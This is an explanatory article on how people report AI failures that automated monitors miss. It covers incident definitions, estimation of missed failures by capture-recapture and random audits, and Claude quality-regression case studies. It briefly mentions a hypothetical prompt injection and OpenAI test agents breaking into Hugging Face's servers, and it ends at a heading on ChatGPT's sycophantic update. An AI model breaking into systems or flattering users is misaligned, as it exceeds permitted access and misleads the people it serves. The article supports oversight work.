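# Reporting and triage of AI failures that automated monitors miss

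## How a failure report travels from a user to a fix and a public record

AI failure reporting is when people who use, study or are harmed by an AI system tell someone responsible for it that it has gone wrong. It works alongside automated monitors, which are checks on a running system, such as a classifier that scores its outputs, an alert on a metric, or a scheduled quality test. Companies depend on monitors because no staff could read millions of conversations. When monitors miss a failure, the company usually learns of it only if a person reports it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. That figure excludes failures that both people and monitors missed.

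### One failure from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chat assistant that runs on another company's language model. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks how to take her new methotrexate tablets. People with her condition take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill. The assistant tells her, in clear, friendly prose, to take it every day. Because no monitor raises an alert, this is a missed failure (a false negative, in statistical language).

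She mentions the instruction at the counter, and the pharmacist stops her before she swallows anything. He fills in a form on the chain's website and attaches a screenshot and the time of the conversation. Intake is the receiving of reports, including the channel, the form and the evidence attached. A report is one person's account of a suspected failure, so if three customers report the same wrong answer, there are three reports of one failure.

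Next, a member of staff triages the report, sorting it by kind, urgency and responsible team before anyone investigates in full. A complaint about the assistant's tone can wait a week, while a dosing error with a drug this toxic goes to the clinical safety team within the hour.

A report is confirmed when a qualified analyst finds that the failure happened and that the AI system contributed to it. A clinical pharmacist checks the answer against the prescribing information. An engineer checks the log to rule out a doctored screenshot, then asks the assistant the customer's question 60 times, because the same question can produce different answers. In this example, the assistant recommends daily dosing in 3 of the 60 answers.

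The engineers have to fix both the assistant and the monitor. They stop the assistant from stating doses from memory and make it quote the drug's leaflet instead. The monitor would still miss the next dosing error, so they add methotrexate questions in many wordings to the nightly test and build a check that compares any dose in an answer with a reference table.

Disclosure means telling affected parties, authorities, other developers or the public about the failure. In this case, those to be told include the other customers who asked about methotrexate and the company that developed the model. Once a public account exists, an editor can add the case to an incident database, a curated public or shared collection of AI incidents in which one or more reports support each entry. Real cases do not follow this order. The chain should warn those customers as soon as the pharmacist confirms the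 error, long before the engineers finish, and some laws require telling an authority within days.

### What the monitors can and cannot catch

The methotrexate answer could get past all the common kinds of monitor, for a different reason each time.

Real-time classifiers screen a system's inputs and outputs during the conversation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs several at once, each a Claude model prompted or fine-tuned to detect a specific type of policy violation. These classifiers are fast and can cover far more traffic than people can, but they detect only what their builders anticipated. The methotrexate answer contains no threat and no recipe for a weapon, and recognising the error requires knowing the right dose. A classifier for policy violations will pass every answer of this sort. Such errors are a blind spot, a kind of failure that a monitor misses systematically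 rather than by chance.

Developers also review the same material with slower methods. They send flagged exchanges to heavier classifiers that need more time, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, and run periodic checks over aggregated logs, which may reveal failures that real-time classifiers cannot detect. Slower review can also correct mistaken flags. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, Anthropic found that its nuclear classifier was flagging conversations that merely discussed those events. Hierarchical summarization, a process that reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues present the technique as promising but early research.

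The nuclear case was a false alarm, however, and reviewing flagged exchanges misses any exchange that no classifier flagged. A periodic check of all the logs could find the methotrexate answer if someone had set it to look for medical errors, though perhaps days after the customer had acted on it. The log also ends when the customer closes the app, so it doesn't record what she swallowed.

Service metrics are counts and timings, such as error rates, response times and traffic. An alert goes off when one of them crosses a threshold or departs from its usual pattern. These metrics are good at catching outages, but an answer that arrives in two seconds with no error code produces the same numbers whether the dose it gives is right or wrong.

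Scheduled quality tests come closest to catching these failures because they compare answers with known correct ones. Engineers write a set of questions and run it every night or before each release, so the tests cover only what someone thought to ask. Tests that score the final result can also miss faults that users run into along the way. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that users began to complain in early August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse, and that the company had trouble telling these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Willison's blog post on the episode, *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude can usually correct a single mistake as it goes on.

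A monitor's recall is the share of real failures that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real failures. If the assistant gives 100 wrong doses in a month, and a dose checker flags 50 answers of which 30 are wrong, the checker's recall is 30% and its precision is 60%. Engineers can usually raise recall by making the checker more sensitive, but precision then tends to fall and staff have more false alarms to read. Sidhu and colleagues expect that balance to get harder to strike as systems grow. The company can measure precision by reviewing its own alerts, but it can't measure recall that way because the 70 wrong doses the checker missed never enter the alert queue. Reports from people are one of the few places where those missed failures appear.

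### When a failure counts as an incident

Several overlapping words could describe what the pharmacist found, and "flaw" is the broadest. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which studies twelve reporting systems and introduces a new one, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of the system's use. A flaw need not have caused harm, so the assistant's tendency to turn a weekly dose into a daily one is a flaw from the day the assistant launches, before any customer asks about methotrexate.

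In that study, "hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use "hazard", while security professionals use "vulnerability", typically for threats to software. For example, if an attacker could plant text on a web page that made the assistant double its doses, the security team would call that a vulnerability.

"Incident" causes more trouble, because organisations disagree about near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and researchers can search and add to, counts some of them. Its editors' manual, by Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that implicates an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental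 economic organisation, requires actual harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, its paper on the subject, list the harms that qualify:

- injury or harm to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

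An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is a hazard in the OECD's vocabulary, and Perset and Aranda put near misses there. Small changes to the methotrexate story therefore change its label:

| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| The customer takes the tablets daily and falls ill | Incident | Incident |
| The pharmacist stops her in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
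| She sees the mistake herself and ignores the answer | Usually an issue or a product error | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| A built-in dose check blocks the answer | Usually not near harm | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
| A researcher produces the wrong dose in a test, with no patient involved | Issue | Hazard |

Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, an event is near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the outcome, which is why the pharmacist and the dose check are treated differently. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power is a near-harm case, but a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually is not. In the database, an "issue" is alleged harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected, roughly what the OECD calls a hazard.

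Other definitions cover different events. Longpre and colleagues count a real-world event as an incident if it resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, so the wrong answer might qualify solely because it violated a policy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition and notes that no consensus had emerged by July 2025. The laws that require companies to report use narrower categories. Two organisations that publish counts of "AI incidents" may therefore be counting different things, and anyone who runs a reporting channel has to state which definition it uses. The word "alleged" also matters, because the AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations without ruling on every factual claim, so an entry does not confirm the allegation.

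### Who reports, and to whom

Users are the largest group of potential reporters, but fluent prose gives them little reason to suspect an error in a field they don't know. The customer could see the whole conversation but had no way to tell that it was wrong, and the pharmacist, who recognized the error at once, had not been there when it happened.

Affected third parties may have less information. If a doctor had copied the assistant's answer onto a prescription, the patient would know that she was ill but might never learn that an AI system was involved. Reports from third parties still matter because some harms are spread so thinly over many people that developers and deployers may be unable to detect them. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that detection then relies entirely on the people affected.

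Outside researchers probe systems on purpose, so they can supply prompts that reproduce the failure. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that reporting routes existed, in particular OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Employees of the companies involved may see logs and internal discussions that outsiders cannot, but they are reporting on their own employer.

What happens to a report depends a good deal on who receives it. The deployer is the organisation that chose and operates the system, here the pharmacy chain. It can change the assistant's instructions and reference material or switch the assistant off, but it may be unable to retrain the model. The developer, which built the model, can retrain it, and every other deployer of the model then benefits. A coordinator passes a report to all the companies it concerns. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon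 University does this for software vulnerabilities and has begun to handle AI vulnerabilities.

A database keeps a record of failures for others to learn from but does not fix them. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, while the monitor described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* draws on news articles, with open submission still in development. An authority, such as a regulator, can have legal powers that the others lack. In 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguished between mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. It argued for using all three together because each has limitations. In health care, for example, relying on voluntary reports had left incidents out.

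A report sent to one recipient may not reach the others. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients do not share reports by default, and there is little evidence that developers pass them to competitors whose models may have the same weakness. If the methotrexate error affected several companies' models, the pharmacist would have to write to each company.

### What came from aviation and software security

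Much of AI failure reporting is modeled on aviation and nuclear power, industries that systematically collect their failures to avoid repeating them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he had both in mind as models when he began the work that became the AI Incident Database in late 2018. Aviation also supplied the principle of blameless reporting, in which people come forward because they know the system exists to prevent a recurrence, not to punish. According to the AI Incident Database, continual self-examination is part of the reason air travel fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

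In software security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each reported vulnerability one identifier, so that researchers, vendors and government agencies can be sure they mean the same one. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) name CVE as an inspiration for the database, which likewise gives each incident one number and attaches reports to it. In 2024 it held more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident.

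The analogy weakens because AI failures are often harder to reproduce than software vulnerabilities. A typical software vulnerability sits in identifiable code, and anyone who repeats the right steps can reproduce it, but a language model's output varies from run to run. If a model gives the wrong dose in 3 of 60 tries, an engineer who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing a correct answer and might close the report. That error rate is still serious in a popular product. Paeth and colleagues point out that when millions of people use a system, false outputs can reach thousands of them even if the probability of each is relatively small.

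Many AI failures also have no single faulty line of code. Sidhu and colleagues' framework for incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through tools) looks for causes in training data and learning methods, in prompts and tool access, and in errors such as misreading a request. Several of these can combine in one bad answer, so a repair may make the error rarer without anyone being able to show that it has gone. Some AI failures do have conventional causes. Three infrastructure bugs caused the complaints about Claude in 2025, but even then, one bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, so a prompt could fail on one request and work on the next.

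Aviation's blameless culture has not carried over to AI either. A company that records the harms its AI system caused may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit, as McGregor observes, so the firms that best understand their failures are also the most reluctant to document them. Many instead collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without being labeled "incidents".

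## Estimating how many failures the monitors miss

To estimate its monitors' recall, a company needs examples of failures found in other ways. The simplest approach is to count how many recorded failures a person noticed first.

### What incident records show

The 38.3% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite is a count of this kind from Microsoft. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) searched the company's incident-management system for incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 that engineers had mitigated or resolved. They classed an incident as generative AI if it belonged to a service such as Azure OpenAI, or if its title contained a term like "GPT" or "LLM". They found hundreds of thousands of these incidents and compared them with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services.

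| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitor-detected incidents | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people-detected incidents | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to mitigation (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The 38.3% of incidents that people detected includes those found by Microsoft's own engineers as well as those reported by customers, and the study doesn't separate the two. If the totals include false alarms, as the selection rules imply, removing them raises people's share only to 39.4% and leaves monitors with 60.6%. Counting the incidents that nobody noticed would lower the monitors' share further.

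Engineers also took longer to mitigate incidents that people detected than those that monitors detected. Monitor alerts reached the right team on the first attempt in 90.7% of cases, partly because the ticket names the failing service, while 14.3% of the incidents that people detected had to change teams. But generative AI incidents took longer than others whether people or monitors detected them, so late or badly routed reports can't explain the whole gap in the table's last row.

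Much of the 38.3% may be due to how new the products were. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from frameworks built for other kinds of service. Chen and colleagues counted 25.9 distinct monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents in these services, compared with 74.4 in the others. The data are also old, ending less than a year after GPT-4 was released.

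A newer Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), examined all 156 high-severity incidents on one of the company's model-serving platforms between April and June 2025. Automated alerts preceded any customer report in 115 of them, or about 74%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 62%, because the newer study covers one platform and leaves out minor incidents. Its incidents are also mostly timeouts, crashes and overloads, which service metrics catch well. Only about 5 of the 156 involved invalid outputs. Of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed in depth, 14.5% involved invalid output. They note that users often found these, but give no percentage.

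*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system that Wu designed and runs. A person reading the output found roughly 70% of them, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. Wu included an incident only if every automated indicator had stayed green for a time, so the tests were bound to catch almost none. The 70% is more informative, although it comes from one system with one attentive owner. A follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), examines how much of that reading a program could do. Of 24 incidents, 3 were clearly detectable by a program reading the output, and 5 more were partly detectable.

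The detection rate is even lower in public records. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) reports that internal monitoring detected only 24 of 480 cases in the AI Incident Database, or 5.0%. The paper acknowledges that the database probably underrepresents failures that companies catch and fix before anyone outside hears of them. The share of failures that monitors detect therefore ranges from 5% to 74%, depending on which failures the collection includes.

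### Why a hand-picked collection cannot give a rate

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) appears to give a direct estimate. It covers 50 failures, 36 of them from verifiable public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings, company postmortems and press reports. The other 14 are composites that Bajaj built from anonymised company experience. Bajaj counted a failure as "silent" if it came to light only through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent.

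The share of silent failures depends partly on how the categories are defined. Five of the 36 incidents are failures of the evaluation system itself, which Bajaj defines as silent. Without them, 14 of 31 (45%) were silent. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, which is consistent with service metrics being good at catching that kind of failure. A second engineer, working independently, agreed with Bajaj on the kind of failure in all 20 incidents checked, but the check did not cover whether the failures had been silent.

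The larger problem is that the collection includes only failures that end up in court or in the press. Suppose 1,000 failures occur, 100 of them silent, and 19 of the silent ones and 17 of the others become public. A collector finds 19 silent incidents out of 36. If 900 of the 1,000 were silent and the same numbers became public, the collector would still find 19 out of 36. The true share of silent failures could be 10% or 90%, and the collector can't tell which without knowing how likely each kind of failure is to become public.

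The usual confidence interval for 19 out of 36 (37% to 68%) doesn't help, because it accounts only for chance in random sampling and these cases weren't chosen at random. The 14 composites were included to fill gaps in the categories, so they can't test whether the public cases are typical, although Bajaj calls the finding robust because adding them gives 52%.

Larger collections have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit a case after reading an article about it, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Such collections are good evidence that silent failures happen and of what they look like, but estimating how many there are requires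 data from inside the company.

### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

A second search by a different method can find what the first missed. *Deviant Machines* (2026) lists examples from AI companies' own investigations: Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents, and Hugging Face's first automated scan found only a quarter of the secrets it later recovered by replicating an attacker's decoding. In both cases, the later search provided a reference list for checking the first. Capture-recapture estimation is useful when no such list exists and both searches are incomplete.

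Ecologists developed capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, then see what share of a second catch carries tags. Epidemiologists do the same with records of disease, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* explains. Each surveillance system counts as one catch, and a case recorded by two systems counts as a recapture.

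Suppose the pharmacy chain adds a monitor for all kinds of medical errors and sets it to log suspect answers without blocking them. In one month, reviewers confirm 300 failures that the monitor flagged and 80 that users reported. Twenty of these failures are on both lists.

The monitor flagged 20 of the 80 reported failures, or 25%. If reported failures are typical of all failures, then the monitor flagged 25% of everything, and its 300 are a quarter of the total:

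N = (300 × 80) / 20 = 1,200

This simple estimate tends to run high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer at all when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

N = (301 × 81) / 21 − 1 = 1,160

The two lists together hold 300 + 80 − 20 = 360 different failures, so about 800 escaped both the monitor and the users. The standard variance formula shows how rough that figure is:

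variance = (301 × 81 × 280 × 60) / (21² × 22) ≈ 42,200

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 205, so the 95% interval for the total is roughly 760 to 1,560. If the method's assumptions hold, between 400 and 1,200 failures escaped both.

A list's recall is the number of failures on it divided by the estimated total. In this example, the monitor's recall is 26% and the users' is 7%. *The Czech Surveillance System for Invasive Pneumococcal Disease, 2008-2013* uses the same formula for a disease-reporting system. Epidemiologists call the result sensitivity.

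### When the estimate goes wrong

The method assumes that both lists cover the same period and the same traffic, that every entry is a real failure, and that staff match the lists correctly. It also assumes that being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. The table shows the results of Chapman's formula for five months of invented data.

| What happens | Flagged | Reported | On both lists | Estimate | True total |
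|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 300 | 80 | 20 | 1,160 | 1,200 |
| Staff miss half of the matches | 300 | 80 | 10 | 2,215 | 1,200 |
| 120 of the flags are false alarms | 300 | 80 | 20 | 1,160 | 720 |
| The monitor blocks three quarters of the failures it flags | 300 | 65 | 5 | 3,310 | 1,200 |
| Some failures are obvious to both | 300 | 80 | 20 | 1,160 | 3,400 |

How reports are matched across sources can affect the estimate more than anything else. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* compares police and hospital records, and its estimate changed far more with the matching rules than with differences in how likely each source was to capture a case. If a reporting chain collects user reports without the time or identifier of the conversation, it will miss matches and overestimate the number of failures. Poor record-keeping has the same effect.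 *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) raises the possibility that a database stores only the first few sources for each event, which would make the overlap between sources look too small. A support team also reduces the recorded overlap when it closes a ticket as "already known" without logging it.

Blocking distorts the estimate in a different way, because users can't report failures that never reach them and the two lists therefore overlap less. Users in the example report one in 15 of the failures that reach them. While the monitor only logs, all 300 flagged failures reach users, who report 20. If the monitor starts blocking three quarters of them, only 75 get through and users report 5. The estimate nearly triples even though the assistant makes as many errors as before. If the monitor blocked everything it flagged, the overlap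 would be zero and Chapman's formula would give more than 18,000. The chain should still keep this useful safeguard on. It can restrict the estimate to answers that reached users and compare their reports with the flags from a second monitor that only logs.

The last row is more worrying because its counts look normal. Of its 3,400 failures, 100 are obvious, such as garbled text, and 3,300 are subtle. The monitor flags 80 of the obvious ones and users report 20, with 16 in common. It flags 220 of the subtle ones and users report 60, with 4 in common. The combined counts are the familiar 300, 80 and 20, which give an estimate about a third of the true total. Applying the simple formula to each group separately gives the right answer, since 80 × 20 / 16 is 100 and 220 × 60 / 4 is 3,300. But someone has to know how to divide the failures, and the estimate for the subtle ones depends on just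 four matches and would be 4,400 with three.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that the estimate is too low when being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, and too high when it makes that less likely. With only two lists, there is no direct way to test which error is present. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources. An AI company might use reports from outside researchers as the third.

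A third list helps only if it is gathered separately. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) showed in *Recapture or Precapture?* that the standard models can give seriously biased results when one source refers cases directly to another. An AI company creates such referrals if its support staff forward user complaints to the researchers, or if engineers add reported failures to the monitor's log by hand.

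The estimate leaves out failures that have no chance of appearing on any list, however many lists are used. For example, if neither the monitor nor patients can recognise a wrong dose of an obscure drug, those errors are missing from the estimate. Failures that are hard for a monitor to detect are often hard for users to notice too, so it is safer to treat a figure like 1,160 as a rough minimum than as a best guess, provided the monitor isn't blocking outputs and the matching is sound.

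### Auditing the traffic that no monitor flagged

A random audit doesn't depend on anyone noticing a failure first. Reviewers draw answers at random from the unflagged traffic and judge each one, in this case with the help of a pharmacist and the prescribing information. Epidemiologists call such a random sample an "anchor stream" when they pair it with another source of cases. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains that the two sources are independent by design because chance alone decides who is in the sample. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after voluntary testing has closed for the day, so that the sampling can't influence who comes forward. The pharmacy chain can likewise draw its sample once the month's reports are in.

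Suppose the assistant gave 200,000 unflagged answers that month. If the capture-recapture estimate is right, 1,160 − 300 = 860 of them are failures, and an audit of 2,000 unflagged answers should find about 9. If the true total is the 3,400 in the table's last row, 3,100 of the unflagged answers are failures, and the audit should find about 31. The audit would take a pharmacist 67 hours at two minutes an answer, and its result would nearly always be enough to tell the two cases apart.

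Reviewing 2,000 answers would not give a precise total of missed failures. Finding nine failures would mean a rate of 0.45%, or an estimated 900 failures in the month's unflagged traffic, with a 95% interval from about 410 to 1,710. To reduce the margin to 200 either way, the chain would need to review about 17,200 answers, which would take more than 570 hours.

Small audits that find no failures are easy to misread. If each answer has probability p of being a failure, the chance of finding none in N answers is (1 − p)^N. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses this formula for repeated runs of a single prompt and points out that zero observed failures do not imply a zero failure rate. The formula also applies to audits. A sample of 300 answers with no failures is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as about 1%, which would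 be about 2,000 failures in this month's traffic. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, reviewers need to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

A company can make the audit cheaper by sampling more heavily where failures are likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest does this every day for harmful posts. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and a model's risk score, but every post has some chance. The analysts then weight each sampled post by the inverse of its selection probability, which removes the bias towards risky material.

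In a simple version for the pharmacy chain, reviewers would split the 200,000 answers into 10,000 that mention a dose and 190,000 that don't, then check a sample of 1,000 from each group. Each sampled dose answer would represent 10 answers, and each of the others would represent 190. If reviewers find 68 failures in the first group and 1 in the second, the estimate is 680 + 190 = 870. The one failure in the second group contributes more than a fifth of that total, so oversampling the risky group can make the estimate less precise if the risk score doesn't accurately predict where failures are.

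Reviewers also make mistakes, and when failures are rare, wrongly condemning good answers does more damage to the estimate than overlooking bad ones. If 1 answer in 1,000 is a failure and the reviewer also condemns 1 in 1,000 of the good ones, about half of the "failures" are false and the measured rate roughly doubles. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction, where r is the reviewer's recall and f is the share of good answers that the reviewer wrongly condemns:

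true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

If a reviewer with a recall of 90% and an f of 0.2% marks 0.6% of answers as failures, the corrected rate is 0.4 / 89.8, or about 0.45%. That is 890 failures in the month, compared with 1,200 at the uncorrected rate. The chain has to measure r and f by having specialists recheck part of the same random sample.

Pinterest labels its samples with a language model, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. This is riskier in an audit of AI answers, because the labelling model may share a blind spot with the monitor or the assistant. Wu built a language-model reviewer that found real problems but also had faults, including one that made it report a complete message as cut off. Specialists need to check some of the answers such a reviewer passes as well as those it flags, because otherwise they won't find the failures it misses.

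User reports are a poor substitute for audits in measuring how common a failure is. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. However, audits are likely to miss very rare failures. If one answer in a million could kill someone, an audit of 2,000 answers has a 0.2% chance of including one, and reviewers would have to read about three million to have a 95% chance. The company depends on the people who receive the answers, or those around them, to recognise failures that rare.

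## Cases in which outsiders noticed first

Anthropic and OpenAI have published unusually detailed accounts of four failures that outsiders helped expose. Two involved Claude and one ChatGPT. In the fourth, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI each had several layers of checks, which failed for a different reason each time.

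### Claude's degraded answers, August to September 2025

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August 2025, about three weeks after users began to complain. By then the complaints were persistent and had become more frequent. Engineers found three separate bugs, all in the systems that run the model.

The first began on August 5. Anthropic was preparing some servers for requests with very long inputs, up to a million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). A routing error sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to those servers, which gave worse answers. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of requests for Sonnet 4.

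The other two bugs came from software changes on August 25 and 26. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into an English answer, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other involved a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The fault sometimes made the software that picks Claude's next word ignore the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault without anyone realising. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

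Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally checks it with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics, has engineers try it, and gives it to a small group of users. These checks did not detect the decline. Anthropic attributes this to its reliance on noisy evaluations and to Claude's tendency to correct its own mistakes.

Noise can easily hide a problem of this size. Suppose Claude answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones (invented scores, since Anthropic gives none). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average falls from 90% to 89.76%. The test would need more than 60,000 questions for that drop to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the average falls to 85.2%, and about 200 questions are enough.

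The average hid a subgroup of users who fared much worse than others. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server as the first. One user could therefore get poor answers for a whole conversation while a colleague saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A failure can therefore look much smaller when measured by the share of requests affected than by the share of users.

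The effect also varied by platform. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs did not affect those platforms. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints seemed contradictory and did not point to a single cause.

Anthropic's privacy rules made the complaints harder to investigate. Its engineers have limited access to users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but a complaint on social media may alert the company to a possible problem without providing a conversation to examine.

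Engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately linked the two because the change seemed ordinary. Statistical methods can help show that a rise in complaints is real, but someone still has to work out which of the company's many changes caused it.

The company reversed the change behind the stray characters on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after that bug began. The routing fix did not reach all of Amazon's service until September 18. For the compiler bug, engineers first reversed the change on Claude Haiku 3.5, where they had seen the problem. They then noticed user reports about Claude Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug, and reversed the change there on September 12. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change on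 that model as a precaution.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, and to build tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening their privacy.

The users were right that something had gone wrong, but not every early complaint was necessarily about a bug. In early August, only the routing error was active, and it affected fewer than 1 in 100 requests to one model. Some who complained then had probably run into it, while others may have received an ordinary bad answer. Anthropic does not say how many complaints it could trace to a bug.

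### Claude Code, March to April 2026

In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating new complaints, this time mostly about Claude Code. It again had difficulty telling them from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the product reproduced the problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes to the product built around the model.

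| Change | In effect | Purpose | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Less intelligent work |
| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper resumption | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| An instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy output | Poorer code |

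The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. They did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, so a test run through the API would have found nothing wrong.

The first change was deliberate. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results, with much shorter waits on most tasks. The company judged this a good trade and explained it in a message inside the product. When users complained, it made the effort setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. After more complaints, it restored the higher default on April 7. Anthropic knowingly accepted a small loss of quality in return for speed, although it writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. Its tests could not measure how much users would mind the loss.

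The second change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning from a Claude Code conversation once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it cleared old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning as a record of why the model made each edit, and Claude kept working with less and less of that record. The bug also stopped Claude Code from reusing stored input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

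This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other, a change in how the product displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The people testing the product were not using it under the same conditions as customers, and they took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

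The third change was an instruction telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and tested the results with a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation, which Anthropic had not run before release, showed a 3% drop.

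Anthropic says it was able to identify and fix the problems because some people used the product's feedback command and others posted specific, reproducible examples online. A reproducible example is particularly useful for a bug that employees can't see on their own machines, because it shows the conditions under which the bug occurs as well as the symptom.

Users can also look for evidence in their session logs, which record what they typed and what the assistant did. Someone who suspects that Claude Code has become forgetful could count how often it reopens files it has already read, before and after a given date. This count is better evidence than an impression, though a change in the user's own work could produce the same pattern. Anthropic's account does not mention such analyses, so it does not show how much they contributed.

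The company said it would have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the product's instructions, and to be more gradual in releasing any change that might make the model less intelligent. It is also improving its automated code review. When engineers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the related code repositories, it found the session bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew that the code was faulty, so the test does not show how often the reviewer would flag good code by mistake.

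### ChatGPT's sycophantic update, April 2025

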